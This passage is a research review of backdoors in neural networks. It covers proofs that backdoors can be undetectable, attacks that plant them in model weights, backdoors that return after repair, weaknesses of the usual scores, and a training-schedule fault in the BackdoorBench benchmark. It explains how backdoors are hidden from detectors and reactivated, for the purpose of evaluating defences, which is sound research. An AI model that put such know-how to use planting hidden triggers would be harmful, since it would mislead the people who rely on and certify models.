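must be close to zero. This difference is the test's advantage over guessing. "Efficient" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The definition covers every efficient test, including those that nobody has invented.

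They proved that such backdoors exist in three cases. Each proof assumes, as most modern cryptography does, that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain mathematical problem.

| What the tester can examine | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Only inputs and outputs | Any classifier | Nobody can forge a digital signature |
| The full model and its training data | Models built on random Fourier features, an older method that uses a fixed random layer | Continuous learning with errors, a problem related to those behind lattice cryptography, is hard |
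| The full model and its training data | Networks with one random hidden layer | Finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of random data (sparse PCA) is hard |

In the last two cases, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Collins, Cumberland and Dunn (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the second kind with ordinary scientific software, and their statistical tests detected no difference from clean models.

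These results apply only when the attacker trains the model, whereas most attacks in ordinary tests only need to alter data. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by altering data can probably be detected by defences such as Spectral Signatures. The signature-based backdoor works in any classifier, but someone who can read the weights can easily find it. The other two kinds of model are much simpler than those in common use.

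The backdoor in the second row may also be of little use to an attacker. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the secret key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the backdoor. The company would therefore gain no special power from the tampering, even though the bank could not detect it.

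### Extending the proofs to modern networks

Three papers from 2026 extend these results to deeper networks, each with a different compromise. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in standard image classifiers, including a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 points. Across three datasets, Neural Cleanse and two other detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

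They also proved that no efficient test can detect the backdoor if sparse PCA is computationally hard. But the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model whose weights contain added random noise. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that ordinary training doesn't produce such models. Choudhary and colleagues reply in effect that a fair detector shouldn't reject a noisy model that works properly and has no backdoor. The proof doesn't rule out that a platform willing to reject harmless noisy models might still catch the attack.

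Eggen and colleagues avoid the added noise by strengthening a direction that the network has already learned for telling two classes apart. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and classes, the attack succeeded between 85% and 100% of the time, and Neural Cleanse found none of the backdoors. They conjecture that detection is impractical, but have no proof that other tests would fail too.

Their results also vary, despite the high success rates. In one vision transformer, the trigger made the backdoored model mistake cars for trucks 95% of the time, but it also fooled the clean model 91% of the time. In another case, the backdoor raised the success rate from 0% to 89%. Some ResNet-18 models lost 5 to 9 percentage points of clean accuracy, and a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the drop.

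Bogdanov and colleagues give the strongest proof. Even a tester with unlimited computing power would have almost no advantage in detecting their backdoors. The proof covers many deep networks, but the first layer must be fixed and random, and must compress the input from $n$ numbers to $m$. The tester's advantage is at most roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, so stronger compression hides the backdoor better. This is also a different kind of backdoor. It lets the attacker find a very different input that gives nearly the same output, but not choose which label the model assigns.

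No one has yet proved that an attacker can put an ordinary backdoor, one that forces a chosen label, in a normally trained modern network and hide it from every efficient test. Even so, the existing proofs are a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a model from an untrusted supplier, because passing every known detector would not show that the model is safe.

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to each input can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows how much the trigger can change the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that makes a larger change. Choudhary and colleagues also recommend repairing models without first detecting a backdoor, although fine-tuning weakened their own attack only in some set-ups.

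The client could also check the training instead of the model. The supplier would have to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm, with random numbers the client had chosen or could verify. This could work for a client who only rents computing power, but it is much harder for one who also relies on the supplier to decide how to train the model.

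## The view that the usual scores measure the wrong thing

A defender who repairs a model without finding the backdoor has to judge the repair by its scores, usually attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. If these two scores miss something important, testing against more attacks won't reveal it. Pang and colleagues thought the usual scores were too simple, so their TrojanZoo library offered six measures for attacks and ten for defences. Since 2024, researchers have found repairs that do well on both scores but still fail in ways that matter to users.

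### Backdoors that return after a repair

After a repair, the attack success rate measures how often the original trigger still works. A low rate can mean that the backdoor is gone, or that the model has kept most of what it learned about the trigger and a small change would make it use that again.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, found a way to tell these apart. They "retuned" repaired CIFAR-10 models by training them for five more passes on 1,000 images. Between one and ten of these images had the trigger and the attacker's label, and the rest were clean. They used five triggered images for BadNets and one for Blended. They kept the numbers this low because ten BadNets images would have considerably raised the ASR of even a clean model.

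They also retuned two control models, one that had never had a backdoor and one they had repaired by "exact purification", which fine-tunes the model on images that have the real trigger and the correct labels. A real defender would have to know the trigger to do this. The table gives averages over four attacks, calculated from their results for a ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 5%.

| Model | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
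|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP (pruning) | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FT-SAM (refined fine-tuning) | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| BTI-DBF (rebuilds the trigger and unlearns it) | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| FST (fine-tuning with a reset last layer) | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| I-BAU (unlearns suspected triggers) | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| PAM (their own repair) | 2.2% | 4.6% |

The five existing repairs were about as good as exact purification when judged by attack success rate (ASR) alone. But a handful of images restored the backdoor in all five repaired models, while the clean model learned almost nothing from the same images. The repaired models must therefore have kept something the clean model never had.

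To find out why, Min and colleagues blended the weights of each repaired model with those of the backdoored model it came from. With ordinary repairs, ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the blend, whereas with exact purification it stayed low until that share passed 80%. They concluded that ordinary repairs leave the weights too close to those of the backdoored model. PAM is meant to move them further away by calculating each training step from a point partway back towards the backdoored weights.

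Retuning is better as a diagnostic test than as a model of a real attack. An attacker who could slip five BadNets images into a victim's later training could probably slip in ten, and would then hardly need the old backdoor. Min and colleagues accept that attackers can rarely change a repaired model, so they also built an attack that changes only the input. It adds a slight, calculated pattern to each triggered image and raised ASR by 66 points on average. They say the attack needs only queries to the model, but their method trains the patterns to imitate a retuned copy of the repaired model, which someone with only query access would not have. Patterns made for one repair had an average ASR of 32% against models repaired in other ways.

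### Dormant backdoors and a problem with the evidence

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for the remains of backdoors inside repaired models. They picked out the neurons that respond most to the trigger and compared how these neurons behave in the repaired, backdoored and clean models. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" is

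$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}},$$

where $N$ is the number of layers and $S^{(l)}_{D,A}$ is the similarity in layer $l$ between the repaired model $D$ and the backdoored model $A$ when both process triggered images. $C$ is a clean model. A repaired model that behaves like the clean one scores 0, and one that behaves like the backdoored one scores 1. The coefficient stayed high in many models whose ASR had fallen almost to zero, so the authors called these backdoors dormant.

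The researchers then tried to reactivate the backdoors by changing the trigger slightly. Across seven attacks and six repairs on CIFAR-10, the original triggers had an average attack success rate of 17% after repair. Adjusted triggers reached 94% when the attacker could read the model's weights and 60% when the attacker could only send queries.

The same procedure also worked on models that had never had a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, adjusted triggers made clean models give the attacker's label 85% of the time when the attacker had access to the weights and 57% of the time when the attacker could only query the model. Small deliberate changes to an image can fool most classifiers, and much of the apparent reactivation probably came from this ordinary weakness. The evidence for reactivation is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the attack with access to the weights succeeded 71% of the time on repaired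 models and 40% on clean ones.

The two ways of looking for a leftover backdoor also gave conflicting results for I-BAU. It had one of the lower existence coefficients in the paper by Zhu, Liang and Wu, but the highest ASR after retuning in Min and colleagues' tests. The set-ups differed, so this isn't a direct contradiction, but neither can yet be treated as the definitive measure of how much of a backdoor is left in a model.

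### Later tests of recovery

Later papers have mostly confirmed that backdoors return quickly, but not that PAM prevents this. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the retuning test with ten attacks on CIFAR-10, including the adaptive attacks Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. They also proposed their own repair, BI-BAU, which generates images that resemble triggered ones and trains the model to classify them correctly.

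| Average over ten attacks | Clean accuracy after repair | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 90.3% | 97.0% | – |
| Repair using the real trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |

PAM failed against BadNets as well as the new attacks. After retuning, BadNets' ASR was 3.9% in the PAM paper and 58.1% in this one. BI-BAU did much better, but it lowered clean accuracy by about six points on this network and eight on a vision transformer.

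The second row of the table shows that retuning isn't a perfect test either. Most of the 10% average comes from one attack, Refool, which uses a faint reflection as its trigger. After retuning, Refool had an ASR of 70.8% even in a model repaired with the real trigger. Either the repair left some of the backdoor in place, or the retuning images taught the model the trigger again. A high ASR after retuning is therefore convincing evidence of a leftover backdoor only if a clean model doesn't show the same rise.

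*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) extends the test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. After repair with Fine-Pruning or CLP, as few as 50 poisoned examples brought back a high ASR. ASR rose more slowly after the paper's own repair, OrthoPurify. The comparison did not include a clean model, so readers can't tell how much of the rise came from the old backdoor and how much from learning the poisoned examples afresh.

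### Stopping the attack without restoring the right answer

Suppose a repaired traffic-sign detector no longer reads a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit, but reads it as a give-way sign. The attacker wanted a speed limit, so this counts as a success for the defence under ASR, even though the detector still misreads the sign and a car relying on it might not stop.

Robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly, exposes this problem. An image can't receive both the attacker's label and the correct one, so ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%. The remainder is the share of triggered images that receive some other wrong label. Suppose a defence leaves an ASR of 4% and a robust accuracy of 70% on 9,000 triggered images. The model then gives 360 images the attacker's label, classifies 6,300 correctly, and gives the other 2,340 a different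 wrong label.

Wu and colleagues found that this missing share rose with the number of classes in the dataset, from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) to the German traffic signs (43), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200). They suggest that a model has more trouble recovering the right label when there are more wrong ones to choose from.

Ordinary classification errors explain part of the pattern. A clean model gets only 58% of ordinary Tiny ImageNet pictures right, so it would misclassify many triggered ones even if the trigger had no effect. These errors can't explain all of it, because clean models do better on the traffic signs (98%) than on CIFAR-10 (94%), yet the missing share is larger on the signs. It would be fairer to compare robust accuracy with the model's clean accuracy than with 100%.

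*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tested three model repairs on traffic-sign data against an attacker who adjusts the trigger after the repair. It also measured how often the repaired models recovered the right label, relative to the original model's accuracy. SAU was best at stopping the attacker from getting the chosen label, but the three repairs hardly differed in how often the model gave the right one. The choice of repair would therefore have made little difference against an attacker who only wanted the model to be wrong.

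### Damage that the average conceals

Clean accuracy is an average over all classes, so a repair can greatly reduce the model's accuracy on one class without changing the score much. If all $C$ classes have the same number of test images and accuracy on one class falls by $\delta$ points while the rest stay the same, overall accuracy falls by $\delta/C$ points. A 30-point loss in one class lowers the score by 3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.3 points on CIFAR-100, and gains in other classes can offset this drop.

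Song and colleagues used D3, which pushes a model's weights away from their backdoored starting point, to repair a CIFAR-100 model that had the Input-Aware backdoor. The repair cut ASR to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, which looks almost perfect. But in each of three repetitions, the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy. The 20 worst-affected classes lost 11 points on average, so the other 80 must have gained nearly 4 on average.

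They looked for the same effect with six repairs, three attacks and three datasets. For each repair, they kept the version with the highest clean accuracy among those with an ASR of 10% or less, as a researcher relying on the usual scores would. The table shows some of their results, in percentage points except for ASR.

| Dataset, attack and repair | ASR after repair | Change in overall accuracy | Average loss in the worst fifth of classes | Loss in the worst class |
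|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WaNet, fine-tuning | 9.83% | +0.93 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets, ANP | 5.07% | −1.20 | 8.78 | 15.53 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets, ANP | 5.73% | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware, Fine-Pruning | 8.35% | +5.17 | 3.60 | 9.67 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware, D3 | 0.05% | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |
| Traffic signs, Input-Aware, I-BAU | 0.85% | +0.69 | 6.60 | 25.19 |

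The damage varies a lot and is negligible in the first row. Some of it would occur by chance, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. Suppose a repair leaves the model as good as before, but in a typical class ten images go from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right. The change in a class's score would then have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and the worst-affected of the 100 classes would usually lose about 11 points. The Fine-Pruning result could therefore be mostly noise, but losses of 25 and 52 points are much harder to explain by chance.

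In 36 of the 48 combinations that Song and colleagues report, the attacker's target class was not the worst-affected class in any repetition. It did suffer most in the 52-point case, as one might expect, since a repair that attacks the link between trigger and label could also damage the label. Different repairs also tended to harm different classes. Of the classes listed as worst affected by either of two repairs, a median of only 22% were on both lists. A user therefore can't tell in advance which classes to check.

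The effect also appeared with other target classes and two other networks. It was milder for two clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, where the worst class lost between 1.5 and 13.8 points.

### What the defence effectiveness rating adds up

The formula that Wu and colleagues give for the defence effectiveness rating (DER) amounts to

$$\text{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + [a_0 - a_1]_+ - [c_0 - c_1]_+\right),$$

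where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are ASR before and after the defence, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are clean accuracy before and after it, all as fractions of 1. The sign $[x]_+$ means that a negative $x$ counts as zero. If a defence cuts ASR from 95% to 5% and costs two points of accuracy, its DER is $(1 + 0.90 - 0.02)/2 = 0.94$. The table applies the formula to some invented defences on a ten-class dataset.

| Invented defence | ASR before and after | Change in clean accuracy | DER |
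|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, with a small cost | 95% → 5% | −2 points | 0.94 |
| Perfect, with a larger cost | 95% → 0% | −7 points | 0.94 |
| Slightly weaker, with no cost | 95% → 7% | 0 | 0.94 |
| Slightly weaker, with a gain | 95% → 7% | +3 points | 0.94 |
| Makes the model guess at random | 95% → 10% | −83 points | 0.51 |
| Does nothing | 95% → 95% | 0 | 0.50 |

A defence that does nothing gets a DER of 0.5, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that a defence is half effective. The first four defences get the same score, although few users would think them equally good. DER gives one point of accuracy the same weight as one point of ASR, and nobody has shown that this weighting is right. A hospital might refuse to give up seven points of accuracy, while a company that expects to be attacked might accept the loss. An accuracy gain also counts the same as no change, because it makes $c_0 - c_1$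 negative and DER counts negative values as zero.

The highest possible DER depends on how often the attack succeeds before the defence is applied. If that rate is 60%, even a perfect defence can't score above 0.80. An average DER over several attacks therefore partly reflects how strong those attacks were to begin with.

DER also misses whatever the scores used to calculate it miss. Song and colleagues' Input-Aware model had an ASR of 86.25% before the D3 repair, so the repair that lowered one class's accuracy by about 25 points would get a DER of 0.93, almost exactly the maximum for that attack. Wu and colleagues propose a second rating to fill one of these gaps, the robust improvement rate, which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy. Suppose two defences both have a DER of 0.94 and a two-point accuracy loss, but one raises robust accuracy from 5% to 85% and the other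 only to 40%. Their robust improvement rates would be 0.89 and 0.67.

### Which scores papers report

Many papers don't report both of the usual scores, ASR and clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of defence papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences report ASR, but only about 48% and 39% report clean accuracy. Overall, about 46% of the defence papers report clean accuracy, which seems inconsistent with their description of both scores as "widely adopted".

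These omissions are sometimes reasonable. A defence that only flags suspicious models or images changes neither score directly, so a paper on one more naturally reports how many backdoors it catches and how many false alarms it raises. But a filter that discards training images changes the final model, as does any repair, and a paper on either should report clean accuracy.

Leaving out the running time is harder to excuse, and only about 5% of papers report it. When Abad and colleagues timed defences, some ran faster on clean models than on backdoored ones and others ran slower. Most users who run a defence as a precaution will presumably have a clean model, so a time measured only on backdoored models could mislead them. Most papers also don't discuss how the defence affects a clean model, and those that do are often vague, though testing a clean control model would show the effect. Nine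 papers measure how well an attack is hidden, about as few as report running times.

### Whether more scores would help

Adding scores has drawbacks. Abad and colleagues complain that non-standard measures and inconsistent names already make papers hard to compare, and a researcher with many scores to choose from can pick the flattering ones. If a new defence is only as good as its baseline and a paper compares the two on five unrelated measures, the new defence will score better on at least one about 97% of the time. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but researchers would still be tempted to pick the favourable results.

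The research on recovering backdoors gives some reason to worry about this. Min and colleagues introduced a test of repairs together with a repair that passed it, PAM, which then did far worse when other researchers tested it. The papers on BI-BAU and OrthoPurify also each report that their own repair resists recovery best. The older repairs failed the test in every one of these papers, so this pattern doesn't make it a bad test. But a good result on a new score deserves little trust until researchers with no stake in the defence have repeated it. Song and colleagues proposed no repair of their own, so this concern applies less to their results.

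The objection is strongest against letting each paper choose its own scores. If every paper on a repair had to report the same list, nobody could leave out unflattering scores, and readers could still compare papers score by score. Sometimes one defence would be better on some scores and worse on others. DER only hides this trade-off by combining the scores with fixed weights.

Several of the missing figures would also take almost no extra work. A researcher who has saved the model's outputs can calculate robust accuracy from the same predictions as ASR, and per-class accuracy from the same predictions as clean accuracy, without rerunning anything. A computer can record the running time automatically. Retuning takes more work, because it needs extra training for every repaired model and a clean model for comparison, but with 1,000 images and five passes it still takes far less computation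 than training the original model.

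## Whether shared benchmarks solve the problem

Papers that report the same set of scores are comparable only if the models behind those scores are comparable too. Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench to provide both a fixed set of scores and comparable models. If it solves most of the problems with earlier tests, then those tests mainly lacked a common standard, but if researchers who use it still publish misleading results, a common standard is not enough.

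### What BackdoorBench provides

Each attack in the library produces either a poisoned dataset or a finished model with a backdoor, which the defences take as input. Someone who invents a new trigger for a data-poisoning attack only has to write a function that turns a clean image into a triggered one. The library then picks the images to alter, changes their labels and trains the model. A researcher with a new defence can run it against many attacks without first getting other people's code to work.

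The project's website has a leaderboard and the files behind it. Visitors can choose a dataset, network, attack, defence and poisoning rate, then download the poisoned data and the trained model. Researchers can therefore test different defences on the same backdoored model, which removes the arbitrary differences in set-up that Schwarzschild and colleagues found between papers.

| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
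|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the library | 8 | 20 |
| Defences in the library | 9 | 32 |
| Attacks and defences tested against each other | 8 and 9 | 12 and 16 |
| Datasets | 4 | 4 |
| Networks | 5 | 4 |
| Poisoning rates | 5 | 5 |
| Results reported | 8,000 | 11,492 |

The 2022 total includes runs without any defence. The 2024 total is about a quarter less than the 15,360 combinations of 12 attacks, 16 defences, five rates, four datasets and four networks. Some of the missing combinations are impossible, such as a clean-label attack that alters 5% of CIFAR-100. The 192 pairs of attack and defence are only 30% of the 640 that the library could in principle run.

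This is still far more than the one to five attacks in a typical defence paper. But researchers publish new defences faster than the library adds them. The library gained 23 defences between the two versions, while the nine conferences in Abad and colleagues' survey published 51 in 2023 alone.

Using the same training method for every network isn't always fair either. In 2022, Wu and colleagues trained all five networks with a basic method, without extras such as augmentation. On clean CIFAR-10 data, PreAct-ResNet18 reached 93.9% accuracy, but EfficientNet-B3 reached only 64.7%, probably because the method didn't suit it. Results for a backdoor in such a poor classifier are weak evidence about a network that someone would actually use. The 2024 version of the benchmark replaced the weaker networks, and all four it uses score above 92%.

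### What the common tests showed

In Wu and colleagues' 2024 results for a PreAct-ResNet18 at a poisoning rate of 5%, most defences reduced the attack success rate (ASR) without a large loss of clean accuracy, and most did well against BadNets. But most defences had a low defence effectiveness rating (DER) against the 2017 Blended attack on all four datasets.

In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found the same weakness when they ran eight of BackdoorBench's defences against Blended on CIFAR-10, with a 10% poisoning rate and eight seeds. Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD did not bring ASR down to 5% in any of the eight runs. NAD left an average ASR of 67.6%, whereas the NAD paper had reported 4.04% against Blended. The two tests used different networks, and the NAD paper chose a separate setting for each attack, so both figures may be correct. But a reader who had only the NAD paper would have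 expected NAD to work far better than it did in *TARE*.

Most defences also had a much lower DER on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the German traffic sign dataset. Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers need to test on larger datasets. Weak attacks could explain some of the drop, because DER is also lower when an attack was weak before the defence was applied.

The common tests also exposed a problem with ABL, which relies on a network learning poisoned images faster than clean ones. This happened in most of Wu and colleagues' tests, but with BadNets the loss on poisoned images sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones. They suggest that the random changes made to images during training disrupt the BadNets trigger because it is so small. The backdoor still worked well by the end of training.

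Researchers can tune a defence to the attacks in a public benchmark. The US government's TrojAI contests avoid this by hiding the test. Contestants submit a program that detects backdoors, and the organisers run it on models that the contestants have not seen. This better tests whether a detector works on unfamiliar models. But outsiders can't look for faults in a test while it is hidden, and BackdoorBench had a fault that outsiders could find only because its files were public.

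### A schedule that never took effect

The fault concerns the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes a model's weights. Networks usually become more accurate when the learning rate falls towards the end of training, because large steps keep disturbing what the network has already learned.

BackdoorBench trains most of its backdoored CIFAR-10 models for 100 passes through the data and lowers the learning rate smoothly to almost zero. For the WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP attacks, it uses a schedule that divides the rate by ten after 100, 200, 300 and 400 passes. This schedule came from the attacks' original code, which trained for 600 or 1,000 passes. BackdoorBench shortened the training to 100 passes but kept the schedule, so training ended before the first cut took effect.

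Xu and colleagues found this in three of the 16 attack configurations they examined. They looked at 31 sets of results on the public leaderboard for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at poisoning rates of 5% or less. In 30 of these, the same three attacks produced the three least accurate models. With a PreAct-ResNet18, the models from these attacks were less accurate than those from other attacks by an average of 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.3 points on CIFAR-100.

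This matters because many defences train the model further. If the model has room to improve, the extra training can raise its clean accuracy, and a reader could easily think that removing the backdoor had improved the model.

### Swapping only the schedule

To separate these effects, Xu and colleagues trained a clean control model for each backdoored model. They used the same code, seed and schedule, but ten altered images instead of 5,000, because BackdoorBench's code doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero. They kept a control only if its ASR was no higher than 5%. For Blended, ten images pushed ASR above 11%, so they used one image instead. They later bypassed the restriction and trained some controls with no altered images, which changed the results by at most 0.35 points.

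They then applied the same defence to the control and measured how much accuracy the control lost. They call this loss the "tare", after the weight of an empty container that one subtracts from a scale reading.

In the main experiment, they trained WaNet and BadNets models with both schedules and changed nothing else. The table gives the controls' results, averaged over 11 seeds. A negative cost means the defence made the control more accurate.

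| Attack and schedule | Control's accuracy before the defence | Cost of fine-tuning | Cost of Fine-Pruning | Cost of NAD | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, rate never falls (original) | 91.50% | −1.99 | −1.68 | −1.85 | −1.84 |
| WaNet, rate falls smoothly | 94.18% | +0.51 | +0.86 | +0.99 | +0.78 |
| BadNets, rate falls smoothly (original) | 93.71% | +0.13 | +1.05 | +0.33 | +0.50 |
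| BadNets, rate never falls | 91.09% | −2.29 | −1.95 | −2.00 | −2.08 |

Whether the cost was positive or negative depended on the schedule, not the attack, in 131 of 132 combinations of seed and defence. Xu and colleagues wrote down their predictions before running the swapped tests, but they kept the record themselves and already knew the results for the original schedules.

Fine-tuning shows how this happens. Before it, the four groups of controls differed by up to 3.1 points. Afterwards, they were all within 0.3 points of one another, at about 93.5%. In this set-up, the cost of fine-tuning is therefore roughly

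$$\text{cost} \approx a_{\text{start}} - 93.5,$$

where $a_{\text{start}}$ is the control's accuracy in per cent before the defence. A control that starts at 91.5% gains two points, and one that starts at 94.2% loses about 0.7.

About three quarters of the gain from fine-tuning the original WaNet controls came in the first five passes, before the learning rate had fallen noticeably. Most of the improvement therefore came too early to be explained by fine-tuning finishing the training that the schedule had cut short.

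The backdoored WaNet models behaved similarly. With the original schedule, the three defences seemed to raise their accuracy by an average of 3.07 points. With the other schedule, the gain was 0.25 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The schedule also affected whether attacks and defences worked. With its original schedule, WaNet reached an ASR of at least 90% in eight of 11 runs, and 75%, 64% and 37% in the other three. With the smooth schedule, it reached at least 90% in all 11. A researcher who trained one WaNet model with the original schedule therefore had a better than one in four chance of testing a defence against an attack that had partly failed. For BadNets, the three defences cut ASR to 5% or less in all 33 runs with the smooth schedule, but in only 15 of 33 when the learning rate never fell.

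The reversal also appeared with BPP, with CIFAR-100 and with a different network. Xu and colleagues also created it in BackdoorBox, another library of attacks and defences. BackdoorBox trains WaNet for 200 passes and cuts the learning rate after 150 and 180. When they shortened the training to 100 passes without moving the cuts, fine-tuning raised the control's accuracy by 6.1 points. When they moved the cuts to 50 and 75 passes, the gain disappeared.

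### What the defences did to clean models

The controls also show how much damage a defence does to a model that was never backdoored. The table compares this with the damage to backdoored models, using BackdoorBench's BadNets set-up on CIFAR-10. The figures are averages over 11 seeds.

| Defence | Points lost by the backdoored model | Points lost by the clean control |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
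| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| ABL | 9.39 | 33.20 |

Fine-Pruning appears to do no harm to accuracy if one tests only the backdoored model, but it lowers a clean model's accuracy by about a point. ABL does far more damage. It lowered the accuracy of each of the 11 controls by more than 20 points, because nearly all the images that it makes a control unlearn are clean. Someone who ran ABL as a precaution on clean data could ruin a good model, and the usual tests would not have revealed that risk.

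The ANP figure for the control is too low because of another choice in BackdoorBench. ANP prunes neurons up to some threshold, and BackdoorBench picks the threshold that gives the lowest ASR on the test images without reducing accuracy by more than 10%. A real defender couldn't choose it this way, so Xu and colleagues tried a rule that uses only clean accuracy and prunes as much as the same limit allows. Under this rule, the loss on the BadNets controls rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

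The backdoored models started out 2.06 points less accurate than the controls, so they had less accuracy to lose. Subtracting the second column from the first therefore doesn't measure the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. For SAU, it would give −1.31 points, as if removal had improved the model.

Xu and colleagues tested whether they could correct for this. They made clean models less accurate by mislabelling some training images or by training on fewer images. The defences repaired most of the damage from wrong labels but not the damage from missing data. So a defence could change the accuracy of two equally accurate clean models by different amounts, and nobody knows which of them a backdoored model resembles more. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the control's loss of accuracy next to the usual figure without subtracting it.

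### How the fault reached other papers

DER made the fault harder to notice because it counts any gain in clean accuracy as zero. Xu and colleagues calculated DER from the leaderboard's figures for five defences. DER counted a gain as zero in 13 of 15 cases for the three attacks with the faulty schedule, and in none of 25 cases for five attacks whose models had trained normally.

Removing this feature of DER would have made things worse, though, because each point of accuracy gained would then have added half a point to the score (on a scale of 0 to 100), and a defence would have earned credit for the benchmark's poor training. Xu and colleagues suggest comparing the repaired model with a normally trained clean model instead. Measured this way, the three defences lose 0.59 points on WaNet with the original schedule and 0.77 with the other schedule, so the choice of schedule hardly matters.

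To see how widely the badly trained BackdoorBench models had affected later work, they collected 252 papers that cite BackdoorBench and read the 48 they could obtain that propose a defence against backdoors already in a model or dataset. Thirteen of the 48 reuse BackdoorBench's backdoored models. In at least seven of those thirteen, older defences seem to improve the badly trained models, and the authors don't comment on it. None of the 48 papers mentions that the models had trained badly.

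Two papers make claims about how a defence affects accuracy that depend on the affected results. One paper introduced TSBD, a defence that resets some of a model's weights and then fine-tunes the model. The paper reported an average accuracy of 91.70% over eight attacks, "higher than the original No Defense models" at 91.34%. When the WaNet and Input-Aware attacks are excluded, average accuracy is lower with TSBD (91.21%) than without it (91.46%).

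The other paper introduced CGD, which fine-tunes a model on training images that a separate AI model has judged to be clean. It reported that CGD raised accuracy by 3.4% on WaNet and attributed this to unlearning the poisoned images. Xu and colleagues ran both defences again with the released code:

| Defence and schedule | Change in the backdoored WaNet model | Change in the clean control |
|---|---|---|
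| TSBD, rate never falls (original) | +2.90 | +1.11 |
| TSBD, rate falls smoothly | −0.43 | −2.59 |
| CGD, rate never falls (original) | +3.69 | +2.43 |
| CGD, rate falls smoothly | +1.00 | −0.41 |

With the original schedule, the control, which had no backdoor to remove, still showed 38% of TSBD's gain and 66% of CGD's. Both defences made a normally trained control less accurate.

A third paper, on the training-time defence PDB, may have a similar problem. On Tiny ImageNet with a vision transformer, PDB raised accuracy on average only because it gained 11.9 points on WaNet and 10.2 on BPP. It lost accuracy on the other four attacks. Xu and colleagues did not swap the schedule in this setting, so they can't say that the schedule caused the gains.

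Only two of the 48 papers have this problem, and in both it affects a particular claim about accuracy, not the evidence that the defence removes backdoors. The count is a little uncertain because one person classified all the papers and the team couldn't obtain 11 others.

### How serious the fault is

The fault has little effect on which defence looks best against a given attack. Every defence starts from the same backdoored model, so a low starting accuracy helps or hurts them all. When Xu and colleagues retrained the WaNet models with the smooth schedule, the order by DER changed in three of 28 pairs of defences. The defences in those three pairs had not differed reliably across seeds before the retraining.

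The fault matters more when someone compares costs across attacks, averages them, or claims that a defence is better than no defence. People often use leaderboards to do these things.

Whether "error" is the right word is also debatable. Xu and colleagues note that the 2022 BackdoorBench paper listed the schedule for WaNet and Input-Aware and said that attacks which control the training did not follow the default. A real attacker could hand over a badly trained model, and a defender who fine-tuned it would gain accuracy, so the reported figures correctly describe that situation. The mistake is to attribute the gain to removing the backdoor, or to compare it with figures for attacks whose models had trained properly.

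Correcting the schedule would not remove every misleading gain. SIG has a normal schedule in BackdoorBench, but at a poisoning rate of 10% it lowers the model's clean accuracy to 84.6%, and fine-tuning then raises that accuracy by 6.2 points. BadNets models trained for 30 passes instead of 100 also gained about two points from fine-tuning, even though their learning rate had fallen normally. A defence will seem to improve any model whose accuracy starts below the level the defence brings it to, whatever the reason for the low start.

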